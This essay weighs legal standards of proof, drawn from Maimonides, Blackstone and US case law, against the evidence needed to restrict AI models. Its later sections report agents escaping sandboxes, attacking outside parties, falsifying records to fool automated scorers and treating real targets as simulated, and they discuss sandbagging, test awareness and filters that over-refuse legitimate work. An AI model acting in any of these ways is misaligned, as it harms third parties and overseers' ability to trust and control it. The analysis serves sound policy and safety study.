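The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen said that everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing. He compared Blackstone's maxim to arming soldiers with bad guns on the grounds that it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. The comparison is a little unfair, since a high standard of proof is more like telling soldiers to hold their fire until they are sure of the target, but soldiers who hold their fire for too long also get people killed. If one in fifty of Maimonides' thousand freed murderers killed again, twenty people would die to save one innocent person from execution. Someone could still defend the rule by arguing that killings by the state are worse than killings by criminals, but they would have to argue that a killing by the state is more than twenty times as bad.

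Stephen added that the answer also depends partly on how the innocent man came to be suspected. This less-noticed part of his reply matters for AI. Unlike a man who happens to be standing near a corpse, a developer that trains a model on virology and advertises the model's skill at laboratory work has invited suspicion. It has less reason to complain if testers examine the model closely and sometimes get it wrong.

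The rabbis had the same dispute. According to Mishnah Makkot 1:10, a Sanhedrin that executes one person in seven years is bloodthirsty. Rabbi Elazar ben Azarya says one in seventy years. Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva say that if they had sat on the court, nobody would ever have been executed. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel replies that they would have increased the number of murderers among the Jewish people. He objects that Tarfon and Akiva count only the people the court might kill and leave out those whom undeterred murderers would kill. The passage ends with this objection, which Maimonides does not answer when he writes "at worst."

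Shimon ben Gamliel's prediction is open to doubt, since a court can deter murderers without executing them. Similarly, if nobody restricts a dangerous AI model, police, vaccine makers and software engineers can still limit some of the damage from its misuse. The better they do this, the less harm results from failing to restrict the model.

Epps took the objection further in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, arguing that Blackstone's principle could leave even innocent defendants worse off. The principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes, which is no longer true. States can deter crime either by convicting more offenders or by punishing them more harshly, so a system that convicts fewer people may impose longer sentences, including on any innocent people it convicts. If more guilty people go free and crime rises, the police will make more arrests,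 and the courts will have more chances to convict the wrong person. And where the public believes that courts almost never convict the innocent, a wrongly convicted person finds it harder to get a job or be believed.

Epps's critics made good points. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, replied that police, prosecutors and legislators would do many of these things whatever the standard of proof, and he defended Blackstone's principle as a way of promoting equality. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur used research on happiness to argue that being convicted at all hurts people much more than the length of the sentence does. If so, sparing some innocent people a conviction is worth giving others longer sentences. Epps conceded that he had not shown the principle harms the innocent on balance, and said it was too early to change laws because of his argument. He still maintained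 that intuitions about a single trial give little guidance for designing a whole system.

The criticism doesn't refute that claim, and a standard of proof for AI could have similar side effects. A government that has to wait for near-certainty might do nothing for years and then, after a disaster, ban far more than it needed to. This is speculation, as Epps's own examples partly were.

### How the public ranks the two mistakes

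Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 12,000 Americans and found that 63 percent overall rated convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally harmful. Lawyers tend to assume that everyone agrees with Blackstone that convicting the innocent is worse. The first results surprised Garrett and Mitchell, so they used several national samples and asked the question in more than one way. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents rated the errors as equally harmful, and so did at least half of respondents when asked about particular crimes, from rape to drunk driving. A sizeable minority thought that acquitting the guilty was worse.

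Few respondents probably wanted the 50 percent standard that this answer implies. Some people choose the middle option in any survey, and others may call both errors equally bad because they don't want to accept either. But people's answers do predict their verdicts. In one experiment, Garrett and Mitchell showed mock jurors the same evidence. Jurors who most wanted to avoid acquitting the guilty convicted 58 percent of the time, while those who most wanted to avoid convicting the innocent did so 25 percent of the time.

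The same researchers and two colleagues later had mock jurors read about a burglary trial, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice. In one version, the defence lawyer invoked Blackstone's maxim, but jurors who were inclined to convict were no less likely to do so. The pattern also appears outside the United States. Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*, a study of German opinion, says that people around the world increasingly put punishing the guilty ahead of sparing the innocent.

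A majority can be wrong about what innocent people deserve, and these surveys didn't cover AI. But someone who thinks wrongly condemning an AI model is 1,000 times as bad as clearing a dangerous one can't just appeal to common sense, because most Americans don't accept even a ratio of 10 for human beings.

### What a false alarm costs in AI

The mildest restriction in common use is a filter that refuses requests on certain topics. Suppose 10,000 biologists each send a model 20 legitimate requests a day and the filter wrongly refuses one in a hundred. That makes 2,000 wrongful refusals a day. Most would only require a few minutes of rewording, but a few might hold up work on a vaccine. A developer can reduce these disruptions by checking who its users are and giving approved laboratories a version with fewer filters.

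In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the safeguards on its new model as so strong that many users had complained they were "overly broad". Anthropic presented the complaints as a sign of strength and gave no refusal rate. Complaints are also a lopsided guide to a filter's mistakes, because a security researcher whose request is blocked knows about it and can write to the company, while an attacker who gets past the filter has no reason to report it.

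Restrictions can also do harm in cybersecurity, even when the finding behind them is correct. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or help the software's owner fix them first. If a filter blocks both uses, the owner loses some protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects the same AI systems that create dangers to be among the best tools for defending against them.

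Withdrawing a model entirely does more harm. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after launch, according to Stan (2026) in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The models were off the market for twenty days, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

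The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known flaws. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it wrote. But if Anthropic was right, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. How bad a miss is depends on how much harm the restriction would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm the model could do.

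The losses from a delay are harder to estimate. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect it better from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

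Outsiders thought it was tiny. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Both judgements could be correct, because a company can lose a good part of its lead over its rivals in six weeks with almost no harm to the world.

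Repeated waits would add up to a longer delay. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. They calculated that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if continued, would postpone it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. All of these numbers are forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

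OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a more concrete case. It lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On the first day, an AI agent in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network controls and reached an outside chatbot. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models and decided not to resume the interrupted training run. The pause did not affect ordinary ChatGPT users. The company lost eleven days and whatever it had spent on the abandoned run.

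OpenAI also announced on September 28 that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement from the company's head of safety systems, who said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Customers want persistence, so part of what OpenAI withheld as a danger was also an improvement.

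### What a miss costs

The misses discovered so far have done limited damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same summer, other OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions on American government websites, though *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports no sign that they disclosed private information. Anthropic's models got out of badly configured tests and into real companies' computers, and according to 北京商报, two of those companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. People may therefore not discover a miss even after it has done some harm.

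People worry that a miss could do much more harm in AI than in court. An acquitted murderer might kill a few more people. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, warned in a September 2026 interview that misuse of AI could contribute to a disaster that kills a billion. This is a guess about the worst case, and it would be a mistake to count a billion deaths for every miss, because a dangerous model causes a disaster only if somebody wants to cause one, gets past the remaining obstacles and wouldn't have managed it otherwise. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that releasing a model helps someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll of the miss is then 10,000 deaths, which is still far worse than the harm done by a clumsy filter.

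Whether a company can correct a miss depends on how it released the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can add a filter when it discovers a danger, or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. If it publishes the weights, people can download and copy them, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The company can take down the original file, but it can't recall the copies. Thieves who steal the weights can do the same things with them, which is why Anthropic wanted better security before training its next model.

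Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is therefore the mistake in AI that most resembles an execution, and it is a miss, a failure to call a dangerous system dangerous. A developer that withholds the weights of a safe model can still publish them a year later, although researchers will have lost a year's use of them. Irreversibility was one of the best reasons to require strong proof before a court executes someone. When a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, the same reason favours withholding them on much weaker evidence of danger.

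### How the costs change the standard

Suppose a filter would deprive users of 1 unit of benefit and would prevent 101 units of harm if the model is dangerous. A false alarm loses 1 unit. A miss loses 100, because leaving the model alone allows 101 units of harm but keeps the 1 unit of benefit. By the formula for the standard of proof, the filter is justified whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 percent, so a developer should add it even to a model that is 98 percent likely to be harmless.

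The standard of proof rises as the restriction becomes more burdensome or prevents less harm. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much the standard can change.

| Restriction | Benefit lost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 1 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Filter that blocks much legitimate work | 10 | 101 | 10 | 91 | 9.9% |
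| Withholding the model for a year | 50 | 101 | 50 | 51 | 49.5% |
| Withholding a very useful model for good | 100 | 101 | 100 | 1 | 99.0% |
| Narrow filter when rival models offer nearly the same help | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Narrow filter against a much larger disaster | 1 | 10,001 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

If testers think a model is 5 percent likely to be dangerous, the table supports the narrow filter but not the clumsier one, let alone keeping the model from the public. Requiring 99.9 percent for every measure would set the threshold far too high for the narrow filter, while requiring only 1 percent would keep many useful models off the market permanently.

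The standard of proof is still high when a restriction is severe or permanent, or when people would lose a great deal by it. But in this example it reaches 99.9 percent only when the lost benefit is 99.9 percent of the harm prevented, and such a restriction would hardly be worth imposing even on a model that everyone knew to be dangerous. If the lost benefit exceeded the harm prevented, the restriction would be a mistake even with perfect proof, as hanging a pickpocket would be.

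Most people don't count a murderer's punishment as a loss in the way they count an innocent man's. The penalty can be terrible if the defendant is innocent and still be acceptable if he is guilty, so it makes sense for criminal courts to treat a wrongful conviction as many times worse than a wrongful acquittal. Withdrawing an AI model is different, because the users of a dangerous model are mostly as innocent as the users of a safe one, and they lose about as much when a company withdraws their model.

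A false alarm could do extra harm that a correct restriction would not. For instance, people might ignore the next warning, or a legislature might permanently ban a harmless line of research. Such harms could raise the standard of proof, but if a miss does 100 units of harm, a false alarm would have to do 100,000 units in total before the standard reached 99.9 percent.

The strongest case for a high standard of proof involves long delays to something very valuable. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a delay to AI postponed that benefit equally, each day of delay would mean about 16,000 more deaths. The three-day delay that Lifland estimates for Anthropic's postponed training run would mean about 49,000 more deaths, and Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay about two million. Suppose the danger, if real, is a pandemic that would certainly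 kill 10 million people unless the delay prevented it, and that the delay would do so. The three-day delay is then worth it if the danger is more than about 0.5 percent likely to be real, and the 126-day delay if it is more than about 21 percent likely.

Those percentages depend heavily on the assumption that a dangerous model would certainly lead to the pandemic. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the expected harm falls to 100,000 lives. The three-day delay is then worth it only if the probability that the model is dangerous is at least about 49 percent, and the 126-day delay is not worth it even if the model is definitely dangerous.

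## Proving guilt and guarding against danger

In Maimonides' law code, the *Mishneh Torah*, a court may execute a murderer only on the testimony of eyewitnesses, but people trying to prevent a death may act on much less evidence. While the man with the bloody knife is still chasing his enemy down the street, anyone who sees him has a duty to stop him, and to kill him if nothing milder will work. Once he is standing over the dying man, no court may execute him, because no one saw the stabbing. Restrictions on AI are mostly meant to prevent harm, so the lower standard of proof may suit them better.

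### Stopping a killer before he kills

In *The Laws of Murderers and the Protection of Life*, part of his legal code, Maimonides forbids witnesses to kill a murderer before he has stood trial. He explains that this rule protects only people who have already committed their crime. Jewish law calls a person who is chasing somebody to kill them a *rodef*, or pursuer, and every Jew must try to save the person being chased, even if the pursuer is a child. Rescuers warn the pursuer, but he need not acknowledge the warning, and if he keeps going they may use force.

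These rescuers know less than the people who found the dripping knife, because those witnesses saw both a chase and a dying man, and a rescuer sees only the chase. The pursuer might only want to frighten his enemy, or might lose his nerve before he attacks. Maimonides doesn't say how probable the killing must be before a rescuer may act, but he can't require certainty, because nobody can be certain of a killing that hasn't happened yet.

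Instead, he strictly limits the force rescuers may use. If they can stop the pursuer by breaking his leg or striking his hand, they must do no more than that. A rescuer who kills the pursuer when wounding him would have been enough has shed blood and deserves to die, although no court may execute him. The equivalent in AI would be a company that withdrew a whole model when a narrow filter would have prevented the harm.

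A bystander who could save the victim but does nothing also commits an offence, breaking one positive commandment and two prohibitions. Courts do not flog people for this, because it involves no action, but Maimonides calls it very serious. He would therefore not accept "we didn't do anything" as an excuse from a developer who failed to prevent a disaster.

Maimonides relaxes the standard of evidence only when there is a victim to rescue, so the permission to act early covers attacks on other people, meaning murder and certain kinds of rape. Nobody may kill a man who is on his way to worship an idol or break the Sabbath, though both are capital crimes. A court has to wait until he commits the crime and then try him.

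According to Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Theft 9*, Maimonides lets a householder kill a burglar who is breaking in, by day or by night, even if the burglar has come for money. He presumes that the burglar will kill the owner if the owner resists. The householder must spare the burglar only if it is as clear as the sun that the burglar would not kill him. Maimonides exempts a father who breaks into his son's house, because he is sure that a father would not kill his son, but he does not exempt a son who breaks into his father's house. In a garden or a field, where owners are seldom present, he presumes that a thief wants only money, so nobody may kill the thief. The permission to kill a burglar also ends as soon as the burglar turns to leave or other people surround him.

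This is close to a rule-out standard, because inconclusive evidence counts against the burglar. For AI, a rule-out standard means that safeguards apply unless the developer can show that a model has not reached a threshold.

The ancient rabbis had disagreed about whether a householder may kill a burglar whose intentions are unclear. Sefaria's *Ba Ba'Machteret*, a collection of texts on self-defence, includes a Talmud passage with two contradictory rulings. The first allows the householder to kill only if the burglar clearly means to kill him. The second allows it unless the burglar clearly comes in peace. The Talmud reconciles them by applying the first to fathers who rob their sons and the second to sons who rob their fathers. The burden of proof therefore depends on what people already know about that kind of intruder. For an AI system, it could likewise depend on what similar models have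 turned out to be able to do.

Maimonides also lets a court jail someone while it waits for evidence. In a chapter on Sefaria, he describes a case in which one man hits another with a stone or a fist. The judges assess whether the victim will die, and if they expect him to, they jail the attacker at once. If the victim dies, the court executes the attacker. If the victim recovers well enough to walk around the market without support, the attacker pays damages and goes free.

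When the court jails the attacker, it already knows he struck the blow and is guessing only whether the blow will be fatal. If the guess is wrong, he loses some time rather than his life. A developer that delays a release for a few weeks while specialists finish their tests is in much the same position as the judges. But Maimonides doesn't always prefer caution. If the judges expect the victim to live, the attacker pays damages and faces no further penalty, even if the victim later gets worse and dies.

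### Doubtful danger and the Sabbath

Working on the Sabbath can be a capital offence, yet Maimonides tells people to do it whenever someone's life may be in danger. If one doctor thinks a patient needs treatment that breaks the Sabbath and another disagrees, the treatment goes ahead, according to his text on Sefaria. If a building collapses and nobody knows whether a man is under it, rescuers dig. *Mishnah Yoma 8:5* (Schwartz, 2009) explains the older ruling behind this, which covers doubt about whether the man is there and whether he is still alive.

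Maimonides does not blame rescuers who turn out to be wrong. Someone who hears that a child has fallen into the sea and casts a net has done nothing wrong if he pulls up only fish. If doctors say that a patient needs a fig and ten people each run to bring one, all ten are blameless. Rescuers do not have to ask a court for permission first, and Maimonides forbids them to hesitate.

Maimonides applies the same thinking to armies. If enemies besiege a Jewish town for money, its people may not fight them on the Sabbath. If the enemies haven't said what they want, the townspeople must fight, because the besiegers may have come to kill. Near the border, they must fight even if the enemies want only straw, because, according to the notes on Sefaria, losing such a town could expose the whole country.

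Maimonides also uses the number 1,000 in a case about rescue on the Sabbath. A thousand gentiles and one Jew are in a courtyard, and one of them walks into another courtyard, which collapses on him. Rescuers must dig in case he is the Jew. They act on a chance of about one in a thousand, which looks like the opposite of near-certainty.

But this is not really a standard of 0.1 percent, because the same odds can lead to the opposite ruling. If the whole group had been moving to another courtyard when the man left it, the rescuers would assume that he belonged to the gentile majority and would not dig. According to the notes on Sefaria, Jewish law treats a doubt about members of a group that stays in its place as even, whatever the numbers. The example also assumes that nobody may break the Sabbath to save a gentile, which few modern readers will accept as a way of valuing lives. It is good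 evidence that Maimonides tolerated a great many false alarms in rescues, but it gives little support for any particular figure.

A needless rescue also does very little harm to other people. The man who catches only fish has broken the Sabbath, which Maimonides took very seriously, but he has not hurt anybody. These rules therefore support light precautions on slight evidence of danger, but give much less support to burdensome ones.

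### The forewarned ox

Maimonides' closest rule for declaring a thing dangerous is about oxen. He assumes an ox does not normally gore. An ox with no record of goring is a *tam*, and if it gores another animal, its owner pays half the damage, and only out of the value of the ox. An ox with a proven habit of goring is *mu'ad*, or forewarned, and its owner pays for all the damage out of his best property.

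The difference can be large. Suppose an ox worth 20 silver coins kills one worth 200, and the carcass is worth 100, so the loss is 100. The owner of an ordinary ox would owe half of that, but he can settle the debt by handing over the ox, so he loses only 20. The owner of a forewarned ox pays the whole 100.

An ox becomes forewarned after witnesses have testified against it on three different days, in court, with its owner present. A hundred gorings in one day are not enough. The rule has a good statistical reason. Suppose one ox in a hundred is vicious and gores every day. The rest are placid, but have one bad day in a hundred, perhaps because they are in pain, and then gore everything within reach. After one day of goring, an ox is about as likely to be placid as vicious, however many animals it has hurt. After three such days, if bad days come independently, the odds that it is vicious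 are about 10,000 to one. A hundred alarming answers from an AI model in one test session can likewise have a single cause, such as a badly written set of questions.

The status also covers only the specific pattern the ox has shown. An ox forewarned for goring oxen is not forewarned for other animals. If an ox gores only on Sabbaths, it is forewarned for Sabbaths, and its owner still pays half for the damage it does on weekdays. Maimonides also considers an ox that gores whenever it hears a ram's horn, which is rather like a model that gives dangerous help only in response to a particular trick.

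An ox that gores an ox one day, a donkey the next and a camel the day after is forewarned for all three, although it gored each only once. A capital court may not combine testimony about different offences. Maimonides allowed a court to form a general impression of an animal but not of a person. If an AI model is more like the animal, middling results on several tests could properly add up to a finding of danger.

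If it is unclear what an ox has become forewarned for, the owner pays only half the damages, so the burden of proof falls on the person who wants full payment. An ox loses its forewarned status if it stops goring, and Maimonides' test is whether children can play with it safely. It also loses the status if the owner sells it or gives it away, but not if the owner lends it.

Maimonides counts a wolf, lion, bear, tiger, leopard or snake as forewarned from birth, even if it is tame. Its owner pays in full for the first bite, and no witness has to testify about the particular animal.

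Somebody who wants near-certainty before a capability finding could cite the three-day rule for oxen, which provides it under the invented figures above. But the owner of an ordinary ox starts paying at the first goring, before anyone has proved a habit. The proof also consists of real injuries to other people's animals, which a village can bear because oxen kill one victim at a time. A biological attack could kill many people, so waiting for a model to contribute to three of them would be far more dangerous. And a developer whose last model reached a dangerous threshold, and who is now training a more capable one, is closer to the owner of a lion, which the law presumes dangerous from the start.

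### Killers whom the court could not execute

Maimonides seems to demand certainty for punishing people and much less proof for preventing harm, but his treatment of murderers who escape execution makes this distinction harder to maintain.

In the chapter on assaults on Sefaria, Maimonides lists killers whom a court cannot execute because the evidence is defective. The witnesses may have seen the killing one after the other instead of together, nobody may have warned the killer, or the witnesses may agree on the essentials but contradict each other on details. The judges still confine these killers in a cell called a *kipah*. They feed them a little bread and water until their stomachs shrink, and then barley until their bellies burst.

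Maimonides allows confinement in the cell only for murder. An idolater or Sabbath-breaker who escapes execution goes free. His reason is that murder does more damage to society, even though some other sins are graver. So he justifies the cell partly as protection for the public.

A king could go further. Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Kings and Wars 3* allows him to execute a killer without clear proof, without a warning or on the word of one witness. He may execute many people in one day and leave the bodies hanging to frighten others. These powers appear to cover the man with the bloody knife. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Before Sinai*, an essay on royal justice, also interprets them as covering murderers whose cases don't meet the rabbinic court's standard of evidence.

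Ordinary courts also had emergency powers. A man who hires an assassin, or ties up his enemy in front of a lion, has not killed with his own hands, so the court cannot execute him under the usual law. According to Maimonides' text on Sefaria, the king may execute him anyway, and so may the court if the times require it. If neither does, the court must have him beaten almost to death and imprisoned for years to deter others.

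Maimonides insists that such measures are temporary and do not change the law. One of his examples is Shimon ben Shatach, who hanged eighty women in one day at Ashkelon, on unclear testimony and without the usual questioning and warnings. In the Talmud's story, the same sage felt unable to act against the man with the bloody sword.

A critic could fairly say that these rules undermine the clear division between proving guilt and preventing harm. A murderer in a locked cell is no longer a danger to anyone outside it, so starving him is a punishment or a warning to others, as is leaving bodies on display. If Maimonides allowed these measures on defective evidence, he did not reserve punishment for cases of certainty.

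A partial answer for the cell is that many of the defects on Maimonides' list are procedural. If two honest people saw the same killing one after the other, or nobody warned the killer first, there may still be no serious doubt about who did it. The cell mostly relaxes the required form of the evidence, not its strength. This answer doesn't work for the king, who may kill on proof that is unclear in the ordinary sense.

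The division is partly between institutions, since Maimonides held the regular criminal court to a very strict rule and gave other authorities much more freedom. Anyone who quotes his ban on conjecture against a government's restriction on AI is quoting a rule that bound judges but not the ruler. That is no reason to copy the ruler's frightening powers. The rules on pursuers and rescues are better to borrow, because they apply only when there is someone to protect and permit force only while the danger lasts.

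### What modern courts require

American law also varies the standard of proof according to what is at stake. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three usual standards.

| Standard | Typical use | Who bears the risk of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Disputes about money | Both sides, about equally |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, deportation, loss of citizenship | More the accuser than the accused |
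| Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | Almost entirely society |

The Court gave no percentages, and it admitted that nobody knew how well jurors understood the differences. Maimonides also required less proof in money cases than in capital cases. In principle, he let judges decide money cases on their own firm belief, without clear proof, although courts later gave this up because too many judges were unwise.

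The case concerned Frank Addington, who had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years. After he was arrested for threatening his mother, she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted he was mentally ill but denied he was probably dangerous. Two psychiatrists disagreed, and the jury committed him on "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence. Addington argued that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought even a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

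The US Supreme Court chose the middle standard. It thought a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard because a person loses far more from a wrongful commitment than the state does from a wrongful release. It thought proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too high a standard because commitment isn't a punishment, and because doctors and relatives keep watching the patient and have many chances to correct a mistake. The Court also reasoned that leaving a seriously ill person untreated doesn't benefit that person the way a wrongful acquittal benefits a guilty defendant.

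The Court also doubted that a state could ever prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt. A criminal trial is about "specific, knowable facts", but a commitment depends on how experts interpret the facts, and psychiatrists are often wrong. This is the weakest of the Court's reasons for a lower standard, although it may seem to fit AI, where evaluators also have to predict what might happen. Expert error makes it unreasonable to demand near-certainty, but it also means more harmless people will be committed, which is a reason to demand better evidence. The chance to correct mistakes is a sounder reason for a lower standard, and it applies to most restrictions on AI.

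A proven record can lower the standard further. In a later case about people acquitted by reason of insanity, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed indefinite commitment based on a preponderance of evidence that they were insane. It reasoned that a criminal act proved beyond a reasonable doubt shows that the person is dangerous. Maimonides similarly applied a harsher rule to the owner of an ox once witnesses had established the animal's habits.

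A defendant held before trial is the closest modern parallel to the attacker who waits in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987) concerned a law that lets federal courts hold defendants before trial if the government shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The government must show this at a hearing where the defendant can respond. The test resembles Maimonides' rule about wounding a pursuer rather than killing him, because a judge may not detain a defendant if a curfew would protect the public.

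Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro faced 29 counts, including racketeering, fraud and extortion. An appeals court had struck the law down, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three. LexPlug's *United States v. Salerno*, a summary of the case, explains that the majority classed the detention as regulation, not punishment. That label is open to the same objection as Maimonides' cell, since being locked up may feel the same to the prisoner whatever it is called. The label is more convincing for restrictions on AI, because a filter or a delayed release doesn't lock anybody up.

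Neither decision requires near-certainty before the state can protect others by taking away a person's freedom. It would be odd to give software more protection than Frank Addington. Withdrawing a popular model affects millions of people, while his commitment harmed mainly him, but most of them would lose far less than he did. Their number is a reason to count their losses carefully, as the cost ratio already does.

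Drug approval reverses the burden of proof. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has given the Food and Drug Administration adequate evidence that the drug is safe and that it works. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has shown that it harms anyone. Patients who would have benefited go without it during the wait.

Of these comparisons, restricting a new AI model is most like drug approval. Both concern a product that the public does not yet depend on. The maker chose to create it, profits from it, knows the most about it and is best able to test it. Keeping it off the market for a while doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. It therefore seems fair to restrict the model if there is still serious doubt about whether it poses a serious danger.

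The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug mostly endangers the patients who take it, and they can weigh the risk against their illness, whereas a model that helps with a biological weapon endangers people who have never used it. This is a reason to be stricter with AI. But a drug company tests its product for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could test. No developer could prove that such a model is safe in every respect, so a workable rule would require evidence only about particular dangers.

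Drug regulators approve cancer drugs with severe side effects if the benefits outweigh them, so they don't require near-certainty that a drug is harmless. A rule can likewise put the burden of proof on AI developers without holding them to a standard of 99.9 percent.

Once people have come to rely on a model, ordering its withdrawal is more like detaining somebody before trial. The detention law that the Court upheld in *Salerno* entitled a man accused of racketeering to a hearing. The government should likewise have to justify a withdrawal order and show that nothing milder would work, because it is taking away something people already have. Its letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no detailed reasons.

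## What AI evaluations can prove

Anyone who has to justify restricting an AI model, or to show that it needs no restriction, will rely mostly on evaluations. The witnesses Maimonides required in capital trials described something that one man had already done, whereas a finding about a model's capabilities is a forecast of what people could do with it, or of what it would do by itself if given the means. Evaluators don't know who those people will be, how skilled they are or how hard they will try, and nobody has yet put the model in the conditions that matter.

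If the threshold concerns helping beginners make biological weapons, evaluators can't test it by asking beginners to make them. They can grade the model's answers to questions about viruses, but then they have to guess whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer and be able to do the physical work. A model that scores well might still be useless to a beginner, and someone who has learned to get the best out of a model might find it very useful despite a poor score.

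Hacking is easier to test because evaluators can build a practice network from the same software that real companies use. If a model breaks in without help, it can break into similar networks. Evaluators can still only predict how it would fare against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

### Why failing a test proves little

A model that completes a hard task can do that task, unless it cheated or the answer was in its training data. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have chosen poor instructions or tools, or allowed too few attempts. An attacker who has spent months with the model may make better choices.

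Testers also limit how much text a model can write while working through a task, because generating text costs money. Developers measure this text in tokens, each usually a short word or part of a longer one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says a limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may only mean that the run ended too soon. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of its practice networks, and no model succeeded until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand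 what recent models can do.

A larger token budget doesn't always help a model succeed. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at a set of hacking problems, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. Testers can learn this only by running the tests with the larger budget, and if the model fails again, they still don't know whether an even larger one would help.

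Tests can also be too easy. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from earlier in 2026, on its standard hacking tasks, both succeeded almost every time, even on the longest tasks, which take a human up to 12 hours. The results showed the least the models could do, but not the most. This complicates a rule-out standard, because the developer needs a test hard enough for the model to fail and a good reason to think the failure is real.

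### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model's failure can be doubted partly because the model might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training might have rewarded it for seeming harmless, or its developer might have trained it to do badly because a dangerous score would delay a profitable release. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, using software that ran the engine cleanly only when it detected an emissions test.

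The 2026 incidents provide good evidence of AI agents trying to tamper with test results, though to pass tests rather than fail them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It found that at least 20 percent of the agents whose records it studied had shown clear interest in falsifying those records so that an automated scorer would mark their tasks as properly solved. An agent that could falsify a record to pass a test could presumably also falsify one to fail it.

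A model may behave better when it detects that someone is checking its behaviour, which distorts the result even if the model isn't sandbagging. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking exercises at UK AISI and measured how often each model tried to attack parties outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, and three newer Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or fewer.

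The researchers could not tell whether this large apparent improvement meant that the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models did so far more often.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it may do things to targets it considers imaginary that it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32 percent of the same exercises, but in 89 percent of runs it said, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still think evaluators should count bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence. In the real incident that prompted their study, Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, so a model's claim that its targets aren't real can't excuse its behaviour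 towards them.

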